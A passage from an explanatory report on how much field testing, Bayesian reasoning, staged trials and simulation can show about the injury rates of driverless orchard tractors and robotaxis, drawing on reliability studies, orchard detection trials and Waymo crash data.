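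| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision of a measured rate depends on the number of events counted. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the benchmark rate. The 11 billion miles in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement. With 5 billion miles, a real improvement of that size would go undetected half the time. The required mileage rises steeply as the improvement gets smaller, and proving a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

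Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and one estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite would raise the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles and double the crash rate. The benchmark also changes over time. In 1994, for example, the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before they release the cars. Their mileage figures are still valid, but their estimates of how many years the driving would take assumed a fleet of a hundred cars. Ten thousand cars would drive 275 million miles in under seven weeks. Operators of today's much larger fleets can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, but only because the cars are already on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe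 Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until very many of them were in traffic.

### Very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced the same problem earlier, with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

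Testing can still take far too long if developers fix bugs as they go. A reliability growth model extrapolates from the failures seen so far to the reliability of the repaired program. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an experiment in which the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. By extrapolation, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

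Frequent bugs show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

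Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, should give a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) to another *t* hours without one. The probability of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore one half, so the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds to a billion more.

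People later cited this work as setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set one in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. For work machines, the obstacle is mostly the size of the fleet. The tractor's target of one serious injury per million hours is a thousand times looser than one failure per billion hours, and 1,000 tractors could supply the 3 million hours in three years.

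Butler and Finelli found one case in which testers can shorten the test, when a system rarely receives inputs in service but testers can supply them quickly. With one input a day in service and ten a second on the test bench, the million years shrink to 16 months. A driverless tractor rarely meets people, so staging encounters could save many hours in the same way, provided the staged encounters resemble real ones.

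### What the calculation assumes

The 3/*T* bound assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, but a whole fleet can run into the same trouble at once, for example at harvest. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for correlated failures by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. Deliberate attacks fit a constant rate even less well, because a fleet can go years without one and then suffer many in a day. This is partly why Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, doubt that operating experience alone can justify safety.

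The test hours must also include the same mix of work as the claim covers. Suppose all serious injuries happen at harvest, and harvest makes up a tenth of a tractor's normal year. If the test fleet spends only a twentieth of its time harvesting, it needs 6 million hours instead of 3 million. If it never harvests, no number of hours is enough to support the claim.

Underreporting has a similar effect. If the manufacturer hears about only half of the serious injuries, the number of clean hours it needs doubles, again to 6 million. This is a serious worry on farms, where a manufacturer may learn of an injury only if the farmer reports it. Unreported injuries in the benchmark have the opposite effect, because they make human-driven machines look safer than they are and the autonomous machine look worse by comparison.

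The software must stay the same as well, or the count of injury-free hours restarts from zero. If the manufacturer updates its tractors every three months, a fleet of a hundred logs 25,000 hours on each version. The upper bound after an injury-free quarter is 3/25,000 per hour, or 120 serious injuries per million hours. After 30 years of such updates, the fleet could have 3 million injury-free hours, but the manufacturer still could not support a stronger claim about the version in use.

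The tractor's accident-free hours before an update may not show that the new version is safe, even though most updates presumably make it safer. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. An update that helps the tractor recognize crouching pickers might stop it recognizing children. In their view, the only way to be confident that a fix hasn't introduced a new fault is to run the new version for a long time without seeing one.

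A manufacturer might instead use the trend across software versions. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied reliability growth models to 51 months of disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from one of Waymo's cars. Waymo updated the software throughout. In their next paper, the group advised using such forecasts for planning but not for safety claims. A company can use a falling number of takeovers to judge how its development is going, but the next version may still be worse than the last.

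### Combining a safety case with operating data

The calculation so far does not include anything the engineers knew before the first tractor started work. The safety case should also affect the result, and Bayesian statistics can include it. The assessor first uses the safety case to assign a probability to each possible injury rate. These probabilities are called the prior. Following Bayes' theorem, the assessor then multiplies each one by the chance of the observed record at that rate, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

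Suppose the assessor considers only two rates possible. If the safety case is right, the tractor causes 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour, or one in 10 million hours. If the case has missed something important, the rate is 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000 hours. The assessor gives the first a probability of 90% and the second 10%. The fleet then works 100,000 hours without a serious injury. The chance of that is exp(−0.01), or 0.99, at the good rate and exp(−1), or 0.37, at the bad one. The probability of the good rate becomes

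(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 96%.

After a million accident-free hours, the probability that the tractor has the good rate exceeds 99.99%, because a tractor with the bad rate would almost certainly have hurt someone by then. This is far fewer than 3 million hours, but the reduction comes from the assumptions, as the results with other priors show.

| Prior belief in 10⁻⁷ | The other possible rate | Belief in 10⁻⁷ after 100,000 clean hours | After 1 million clean hours |
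|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10⁻⁵ | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 10⁻⁵ | 73% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 23% | 99.95% |
| 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 91% | 96% |
| 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 11% | 21% |

After 100,000 accident-free hours, the assessor's conclusion still depends mostly on what they believed at the start. After a million, the starting belief hardly matters if the bad rate is 10⁻⁵, but it matters a great deal if the bad rate is 10⁻⁶. A tractor that injures someone once in a million hours on average will often run for a million hours without injuring anyone, so a clean record of that length doesn't distinguish it from a safer one. Confidence reaches near-certainty so fast under the first prior because that prior allows only for an excellent or a terrible tractor, not a mediocre one.

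If the tractor seriously injures one person in its first 100,000 hours, the first assessor's confidence that it has the good rate falls from 90% to under 20%.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, suggest that experts arrive at a figure such as 90% through a structured procedure, after studying test results, the quality of the development work and experience with comparable systems. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded on all *n* of its previous projects, an observer with no other information should give the next one a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. To reach 90% on its track record alone, a company therefore needs eight earlier machines that all met the target, and it takes millions of hours to know that each one did.

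### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could justify a probability for every possible injury rate, but they might be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁷". *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from an expert's claim and the expert's confidence in it. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), developed by Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and others, the assessor makes only statements of this kind. The method then finds the prior that is consistent with those statements and gives the least confidence in the claim.

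With a clean record, the worst prior places the 90% exactly at 10⁻⁷, the highest rate that the statement allows, and the other 10% just above the rate that the manufacturer wants to rule out, where a clean record is the weakest evidence against it. If the manufacturer wants to rule out rates above one in a million (the fourth row of the table), conservative confidence reaches 95% after about 830,000 clean hours, or just over eight years for a hundred tractors, and about 96% after a million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in 10⁻⁷ needs 5.7 million clean hours to reach 95%, which is more than the plain 3/*T* calculation requires.

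In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to revisit RAND's figure of 275 million miles. They assumed engineers aim for a car a hundred times safer than a human driver. With 90% prior confidence that the engineers have succeeded, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles.

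Zhao and colleagues note that vehicles for farm or industrial use in restricted areas may have looser targets. In their example, with 90% prior confidence that a vehicle fails at most once per 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to show a rate below one failure per 1,000 miles. For a tractor moving at walking pace, one failure per 1,000 miles is about one every 270 hours. A farm might tolerate unnecessary stops that often, but not serious injuries.

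If the only prior statement in CBI is about a rate of 10⁻⁷, no accident-free record, however long, can justify claiming a lower rate. A failure also greatly increases the number of hours required. Suppose the assessor adds that the tractor's injury rate can't be lower than 10⁻⁹, because brakes and tires sometimes fail. One serious injury then raises the requirement from 830,000 hours to about 7.7 million, compared with 4.7 million without any prior. The worst prior now puts the 90% at 10⁻⁹, where an injury would be extremely unlikely, so the injury is strong evidence for the bad rate. A manufacturer that has relied on a strong prior can't drop it after an accident.

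Vague records can hide this effect. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. They compared an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one who knows only that something failed. Under one set of prior beliefs, a single failure of known type reduced conservative confidence to zero, and no amount of later success could restore it. With the vague record, the same failure could be offset by a finite number of extra successes. The assessor with less information ended up more confident, although having less information shouldn't raise confidence. The tractor's log should therefore record whether the tractor missed a person or stopped for a shadow, not just that a "safety event" occurred.

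### Carrying evidence over to a new version or a new place

CBI also allows a compromise between counting all the operating hours from before a change and discarding them. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence in the old version. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did.

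This is more than the 69 million miles that an assessor with no old data could ask for, because that assessor would have to be 90% confident in the new version on its own merits. Here the assessor's only opinion about the new version comes from comparing it with the old one. In the 20% of cases where that comparison is wrong, the old record is no evidence about the new version, so only the new version's own miles can reduce that doubt.

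For the tractor, with 830,000 accident-free hours on the old version, the same formula gives about 240,000 new hours at 99% confidence and 2.2 million at 80%. A hundred tractors updated quarterly log 25,000 hours between updates, so they would not reach either figure before the next update. A manufacturer that wants to use statistics this way has to update less often, run more machines, or keep the part that protects people separate and unchanged while the rest of the software changes.

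Changes of place or season raise the same question. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticizes the common habit of reusing old evidence either completely or not at all. In its example, a car with unchanged software moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count as about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less. This ratio depends on figures chosen for illustration, so it should not be applied to an orchard, but a farmer moving a tractor from apples to pears should expect the earlier evidence to count for less.

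### Expanding the fleet in steps

Confidence in a machine's safety can be built in stages, so nobody needs to know on the first day that it will be safe for its whole working life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of airliners. The Airbus A320 family had by then made over 62 million flights, while test flights before certification might number about a thousand. Those tests can't support a prediction about 62 million flights. Together with confidence from the assurance work, they may support one about the first six months of a small fleet, and those six months then support a prediction about a larger fleet. Engineers call this bootstrapping. According to Salako and Muhammad, Bishop and others have combined it with CBI to estimate conservatively, at each stage of deployment, the chance of no failure in the next period.

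Suppose the tractor's manufacturer runs ten machines for a total of 10,000 hours in their first year without seriously injuring anyone, and now wants to run a hundred. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion would see only a 9% chance of completing the second year's 100,000 hours without a serious injury. The assessor who started with 90% belief in a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and 10% in 10⁻⁵ would put the chance at 93%. Both have seen the same operating record, so the difference comes entirely from the safety case.

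If the safety case is wrong and the true rate is 10⁻⁵, ten tractors have about a 10% chance of seriously injuring someone in their first year, and a hundred have a 63% chance. Starting with a small fleet exposes people to less risk but produces little evidence. A year without a serious injury from the ten tractors raises the assessor's belief in the good rate from 90% to only 91%.

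## What can trials and simulation show before people are exposed?

A driverless tractor can work for days without meeting anyone, but on a test field experimenters can put a dummy in its path every three minutes.

Suppose a person comes near the orchard tractor once per 100 hours, a tenth as often as in the earlier examples, and every failed stop injures someone. To cause fewer than one injury per million hours, the tractor must fail to stop in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. The zero-event bound from the previous section also applies to encounters, so the manufacturer needs 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 encounters without a failed stop. Ordinary work would take 3 million hours to produce that many. Testers who stage 20 encounters an hour need 1,500 hours, which ten tractors could complete in about four weeks. One failed stop would raise the requirement to about 47,000 encounters, adding almost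 900 hours of trials.

Staging encounters saves less testing time if encounters are more common in normal use. If people come near the tractor once every ten hours, it can be allowed to fail in only one encounter in 100,000, and the testers need 300,000 encounters without a failure, which take 15,000 hours. The manufacturer therefore has to know the encounter rate before it can decide how many encounters to stage. A staged trial can't measure that rate, because the testers decide when the dummy appears.

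The manufacturer must also now claim that the staged encounters represent real ones in posture, clothing, occlusion (how much of the person leaves or grass hide), dust, light and terrain. Suppose one real encounter in 100 involves someone lying in the grass, and the tractor misses half of these people. It could pass 30,000 trials with standing dummies and still injure about 50 people per million hours. The testers can guard against this by laying the dummy in the grass in 300 of the 30,000 runs. But if people lying down make up 5% of real encounters, passing every run supports only a claim of fewer than five injuries per million hours.

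More runs would not show how often people in the tractor's path are lying down. The manufacturer has to justify its mix of encounters with the same records that support its claim about how often people enter that path.

### Designing a detection trial

The test target has to resemble a person to the sensor under test. A draft of ISO's standard for autonomous farm machinery specified a barrel-shaped obstacle meant to mimic the head and torso of a seated person. Steen, Christiansen and colleagues (2016) set out to show in *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines* that the barrel was not good enough for testing cameras. They trained a neural network on 437 frames from five short phone videos of the barrel, then ran it on recordings from real fields. The network detected the barrel on all 14 approaches in row crops and all 8 in grass, but it did not detect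 the people in the same recordings.

A barrel is a reasonable test obstacle for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and so responds mainly to shape. But a camera-based network can learn to recognize the barrel by its color and texture instead. Steen and colleagues recommended lifelike mannequins in several postures, but warned that even these would not guarantee detection of real people. The 2024 version of the standard still includes an obstacle that represents a seated person.

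The test conditions matter as much as the target. Piovaccari and colleagues describe a French test in which the robot faces the standard obstacle in a chamber filled with fog or rain. Testers first run the robot without the obstacle to see whether it reacts to the fog or rain itself. The Japanese protocol for tractors has an optional test in which the tractor must not start moving if a person or obstacle is already in the hazard zone. It's odd that this test is optional, since people often stand close to a parked machine.

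Repeating a run adds less evidence than it appears to. Suppose testers repeat each of 100 set-ups 300 times, for 30,000 runs. If the tractor responds the same way every time to the same dummy in the same place, they have done only 100 independent trials, which rule out only failure rates above 3%. To count as an independent trial, each run needs a newly drawn combination of posture, clothing, position and light.

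The pass criterion should apply to each encounter with an obstacle rather than to each camera frame. In row crops, Steen and colleagues' network detected the barrel in only 37% of the frames that contained it, mostly because many showed it more than 20 meters away. It still detected the barrel on every approach, at an average distance of 14.6 meters. In grass, the distance fell to about 6 meters. Whether that is enough depends on the machine's stopping distance.

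The draft standard required a success rate of 99.99%, but Steen and colleagues found it unclear how to measure this. If success is counted per approach, the standard allows one failure in 10,000, and demonstrating that rate would take 30,000 approaches without a miss. Their recordings include 22 approaches without a miss, which rule out only miss rates above about 13%, even for the barrel. A trial also needs to limit unnecessary stops, because otherwise a tractor could pass every detection test by staying still.

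Developers who know a test course can tune their machine to it, perhaps without meaning to. *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish and colleagues, 2007) describes six experiments with off-road robots in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took precautions against this. A group independent of the developers ran the experiments and gave the teams little advance knowledge of the courses. In the blind experiments, the robots' operators could not see the course until testing had finished. The robots made 296 runs, covering 130 km in 110 hours. Over the program, the number of emergency stops per kilometer fell by a factor of 22, an improvement that is easier to believe because the teams couldn't rehearse on the courses.

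### What trials in orchards have found

Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) developed several autonomous tractors for a commercial orange grove in central Florida, where they shared the work with people. NREC's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture* reports that the tractors drove more than 2,400 km autonomously. At about 8 km/h, a typical speed in the grove, that distance takes about 300 hours. If a tractor met one person every 100 hours, it would meet about three people in that time.

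Dima, Wellington and colleagues (2011), in *PVS*, built a system to measure how well the tractors perceived obstacles. It compares a detector's output with a record of what was there and counts false alarms and misses. NREC concluded that a key limiting factor was reliably detecting people who were partly behind branches and weeds, lying on the ground or in other unusual poses.

NREC then staged encounters to study this problem. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) describes three rounds of filming in the Florida grove and one in a Pennsylvania apple orchard between 2013 and 2015. The team drove a tractor or a pickup truck toward people who stood or crouched among the branches, at the edge of the row, in its center or in a gap between trees. Other people walked toward the vehicle, crossed in front of it or stood up as it approached. For safety, the team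 used a mannequin to represent someone falling into the row or lying in it.

The researchers labeled 76,662 images of people from 455 videos, but the images show only eleven people. They sorted the videos by clothing style and kept about a quarter for a final test, which developers should run only after they finish tuning their detectors.

The table gives results for NREC's detector and MS-CNN, a leading detector for city streets at the time, after both were trained on the orchard images. The score is an average over several false-alarm rates, from about one a second to one every two minutes, and over looser and stricter requirements for how precisely the detector locates the person.

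| People in the test images | NREC's detector | MS-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Typical poses | 62.7% | 59.5% |
| Falling, lying down or on a ladder | 41.1% | 19.1% |
| More than 70% visible | 67.3% | 60.7% |
| 30–70% visible | 47.2% | 40.9% |
| Less than 30% visible | 16.8% | 7.3% |

These percentages are not the chance that a current tractor would notice someone, because detectors have improved greatly since 2017 and a tractor gets many images of a person as it approaches. The differences between the table's rows are more useful. Both detectors did worst on people who were mostly hidden, and much worse on unusual poses than on typical ones. Someone who has fallen may be both harder to detect and unable to get out of the way. A trial with only standing adults in open crop rows would have missed both weaknesses.

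NREC's detector also did worse when it was trained on a different crop. In the apple orchard, it scored 61.1% after training only on apple images and 43.4% after training only on orange images. Adding pictures of city pedestrians to the full orchard training set lowered the overall score from 59.4% to 57.0%, according to *Comparing Apples and Oranges*. So a manufacturer can't assume that a detector that works on streets, or even among orange trees, will work among apple trees.

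In an earlier Carnegie Mellon trial, the software detected the obstacle in every run, but this result is only weak evidence of safety. Freitas, Hamner and colleagues (2012), in *A Practical Obstacle Detection System for Autonomous Orchard Vehicles*, used a single laser scanner on a small electric vehicle. The vehicle could travel at 2 meters per second and took one to two seconds to stop, so they wanted it to detect obstacles at least 4 meters away. They drove it by hand toward a standing person and toward an apple bin and ran the detection software on the recordings afterwards, so the vehicle never had to stop by itself. The software detected the person in all 10 runs and the bin in all 6. With 95% confidence, the 10 runs rule out a miss rate above 26%, but only for that one person standing in a tree nursery.

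Freitas and colleagues learned more when they made the task harder. In grass 5 cm tall, the software found wooden boxes as small as 15 cm. In grass 17.5 cm tall, it found boxes of 25 and 30 cm but could not tell smaller ones from the vegetation. When the researchers raised its sensitivity, it produced false alarms before it found the small boxes. A small child lying in long grass might be no taller than the boxes the software missed, so an orchard's safety case could include its mowing schedule.

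The Florida research gives California a good method for finding out where a detector fails, but some accounts of it are more confident than the results allow. Shutske cited it at a meeting of a California advisory committee on autonomous tractors as a sign that the state is "not totally starting from scratch". The farm news outlet Agri-Pulse, reporting on the meeting, wrote that the study had confirmed the accuracy of features such as obstacle detection. That overstates the results, given NREC's own conclusion about people who are hidden or lying down.

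Perception is also the best-studied part of the problem. Illinois Extension's *Automated agricultural machinery requires new approaches to ensure safety* describes a University of Illinois review of more than 60 papers on automated farm machines. Most of the papers were about how machines sense and respond to obstacles. Few dealt with risk assessment, in which a manufacturer would have to estimate an injury rate from a detection rate.

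### Testing by scenario

In scenario-based testing, engineers describe a type of encounter and then vary its details. One scenario for the orchard tractor is a picker stepping out from between two trees. The details include the distance to the tractor, the picker's speed, height, posture and clothing, the foliage, the light and the slope. Five values for each of these eight details give 390,625 combinations. Staging each once, at 20 an hour, would take almost 20,000 hours.

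Simulation makes such numbers manageable. Engineers can use it to look for the conditions in which the tractor begins to fail, such as a picker stepping out less than 3 meters ahead at dusk, and then stage those cases on the test field. But if the tractor fails in 1% of all the combinations, its failure rate at work could be much higher or lower, depending on how often pickers step out that close. To estimate that rate, the engineers have to weight each combination by how often it occurs in real use.

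### Sampling rare events more often

A simulator that draws encounters at their real frequencies spends nearly all its time on harmless ones. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing dangerous encounters too often and then correcting for it. Let *x* describe an encounter, *f*(*x*) its probability in real work and *g*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the tractor fails to stop and 0 if it stops. After *N* simulated encounters, the estimated probability of a failed stop is

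(1/*N*) × Σ *I*(*x*ₙ) × *f*(*x*ₙ)/*g*(*x*ₙ),

where the sum runs over all *N* encounters. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) sets out this estimator for driverless cars. It is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average, because an encounter that comes up 500 times too often in the simulator counts for one five-hundredth as much. The simulator must still sometimes produce every kind of encounter that could end in failure.

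Suppose that a picker steps out right in front of the tractor in one of every 1,000 real encounters, and that the tractor fails to stop in 10% of these cases and in no others. The probability of failure is then one in 10,000 per encounter. An engineer who simulates encounters at their real frequencies needs about a million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value. If half of the simulated encounters are dangerous, the engineer needs only about 1,900 runs, but must weight each failure by 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, to correct for simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur.

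*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) simulated an automated car behind a human driver who speeds up and brakes. Importance sampling made estimating the crash and injury rates about 100,000 times faster. The gain was about 300 times smaller for conflicts, probably because they are less rare, which leaves less time to save. The accelerated crash estimates converged to the ones from ordinary simulation. This is a good check of the statistics, but it doesn't show that real cars crash at that rate, because both sets of estimates came from simulation.

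The ideal *g* would remove the random error completely, but engineers would need to know the failure probability already to construct it, so in practice they search for a good one. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) starts from the statistics of human lane changes, shifts them toward riskier ones and improves the shift step by step. It also suggests trying the critical scenarios on a test track, which would be an efficient use of a tractor manufacturer's 1,500 hours.

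The method can't correct a wrong *f*. Suppose pickers step out in front of the tractor in one encounter in 100, but the engineer assumed one in 1,000. The true failure probability is then one in 1,000, but the engineer would still get an estimate of one in 10,000, with the same small standard error. Researchers studying car-following and lane changes had records of how people drive. A manufacturer of orchard tractors would have to collect similar records of how people move around them.

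### Checking the simulator against the machine

Suppose a million simulated encounters, sampled at their real-world frequencies, produce 50 failed stops. The estimated failure rate is one in 20,000 encounters, with a standard error of 14%. But if the simulated leaves let through more laser light than real leaves do, the real failure rate could be ten times higher. Simulating another million encounters would reduce the standard error but wouldn't correct the error caused by the leaves.

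Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its results with those of the same encounter on the test field. They can't check a very low failure rate this way, since 300 clean runs with a physical dummy rule out only rates above 1%, and confirming a rate of one in 20,000 would take 60,000 clean runs. Quantities that every run produces are more practical to compare, such as the distance at which the tractor first detects the dummy, the number of laser points the dummy returns, and the tractor's stopping distance. If the simulator predicts detection at 12 meters and the tractor repeatedly detects the dummy only at 7, a few runs are enough to reveal the problem. The engineers should make their predictions before the field runs and include conditions they did not use to adjust the simulator.

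Lidar is hard to simulate well. Kaniarz, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of LiDAR Effects for Autonomous Driving Simulations*, list ten effects that a high-fidelity simulation should reproduce. Freitas and colleagues had to filter out stray measurements caused by differences in surface reflectance, by pulses that bounced more than once, and by the edges of objects, which are numerous in an orchard. *CropCraft* (2025), which generates virtual farms for lidar simulation, notes that most synthetic data for farm robots have been for cameras, with little attention to sensors that measure distance.

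Validation of a simulator can also be too limited for a safety case. *SimTreeLS* (2020) simulates lidar scans of orchard and forest trees, and its experiments found them "similar in nature" to real scans. That may be enough for studying the shape of trees, but a safety case needs evidence on whether a detector misses people behind simulated branches as often as behind real ones.

An unvalidated simulator is still useful for finding faults. If the software fails to stop for a simulated child, engineers have good reason to investigate, even if the simulated grass is crude. If it stops every time, they have learned only that it works in the simulator, because they don't know how closely the simulator matches the orchard.

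### Deere's simulated lidar

John Deere's autonomous orchard tractor, the 5ML, has seven cameras. Miller (2025) reported in *Deere Loads Tech Into New Tractor* that it now has lidar too. Training a lidar detector for it takes many labeled scans of people in orchards, and no public collection existed when Alcorn and Schwartz (2023) set out to make one in *Paved2Paradise*. They worked for Deere and Bear Flag Robotics, which Deere had bought.

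The method combines two sets of real lidar recordings. The team scans orchards with nobody in them, then scans people moving about at one spot in a parking lot. Software cuts a person out of the parking-lot scan and places them somewhere in the orchard scan. It turns the person so that the recorded side still faces the sensor, and deletes points that would be hidden from the sensor, such as those behind a branch.

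Alcorn and Schwartz imagine 200 body types in 200 poses at each position on a 200-by-200 grid, which makes 1.6 billion combinations. Because the software can move recorded people around the grid, the team needs to record only the 40,000 combinations of body and pose.

Alcorn and Schwartz judged a detector trained only on these synthetic scans to be highly effective at finding people in real orchards, including people largely hidden by branches. They based this on looking at examples and gave no miss rate for orchards. They measured performance on KITTI, a public collection of street scans, where a detector trained on their synthetic scenes performed about as well as one trained on the real collection. That is encouraging, but a safety case for an orchard tractor can't rely on a miss rate measured on street scans.

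The method is also meant for training detectors. If a company trains a detector on synthetic scenes and then tests it on scenes from the same software, the test can't reveal mistakes in how the software depicts people hidden behind leaves, because the training scenes contain the same mistakes.

Other companies are working on similar tools. Aalborg University and the tractor maker AGCO built a virtual combine harvester from photographs and scanned it with a simulated lidar (Christiansen, Højrup and colleagues, 2025, *Point Cloud Segmentation of Agricultural Vehicles using 3D Gaussian Splatting*).

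### Can simulation replace field data?

At the California meeting, Igino Cafiero of Deere suggested that simulation could supplement trial data. Cafiero called Deere's process "much more deterministic and much more planned out" than collecting data from many real operations. That is an advantage, and simulation can also reveal failures that engineers did not expect. For example, they may have modeled dusk, wet leaves and dark clothing without suspecting that the detector fails when all three are present.

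A simulation includes dusk, leaves and clothing only if somebody puts them in. Alcorn and Schwartz make this point about earlier methods that mix recorded street scenes. One large collection comes from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, so mixing its scenes would not produce a peacock crossing the road, a common sight in Miami. Their own method lets the team choose what to record, but it has the same limit. If nobody is recorded in the parking lot lying down with a jacket over their face, no picker in the synthetic orchard will do so either.

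Simulation therefore cannot replace field data for finding situations nobody thought to model or for measuring how often the modelled ones occur, and a safety case needs both. It can replace many staged runs if physical tests have validated it for the conditions concerned.

Before exposing anyone to a driverless tractor, a manufacturer can start collecting the missing field data by mounting the sensors on a tractor with a driver. Alcorn and Schwartz suggest collecting orchard scans this way during ordinary work. In their method, the driver notes when a person appears so that the team can remove those frames, because the background scans must be empty. For the safety case, the manufacturer should keep the removed frames because they record real encounters.

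## What do the field records of driverless cars show?

Driverless cars are the best-measured autonomous machines because they encounter people on every trip and an American regulator requires their operators to report crashes. Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's driverless car project, publishes the most detailed record. Fortune reported Waymo's latest results in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

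According to Waymo's Safety Impact page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every injury crash, regardless of who caused it or whether the injured person was inside the car.

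### From crash counts to a percentage

Waymo's cars had 182 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 per million miles, which would have meant about 1,023 crashes over the same distance, 841 more than Waymo's cars had. Waymo's rate was 82% lower than the benchmark.

Some of that difference could be due to chance. If the crashes follow the Poisson distribution, a count of 182 has a 95% confidence interval from about 157 to 210, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. The benchmark adds almost no random error because it covers billions of miles. But the interval accounts only for chance, and the benchmark could be wrong for other reasons.

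The table covers nine of Waymo's eleven crash types. Its intervals follow from the Waymo counts in the same way, with the human figure treated as exact.

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
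| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Secondary crashes | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Others | 20 | 3 | 85% | 56–97% |

Intersections account for almost half of the improvement. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed analysis covering 56.7 million miles, found the same 96% reduction at intersections, with an interval of 87–99%. Waymo did least well in front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of its total. The count doesn't separate crashes in which a Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which a Waymo was hit from behind.

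Crashes that cause a serious injury or a death are much rarer. Waymo had about 3, against 58 expected from human drivers, which is a 95% reduction (interval about 85% to 99%).

### Deaths

Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national death rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would cause about three deaths in the 271.3 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. Even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles RAND's calculation requires. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and if one of its three most serious crashes was fatal, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

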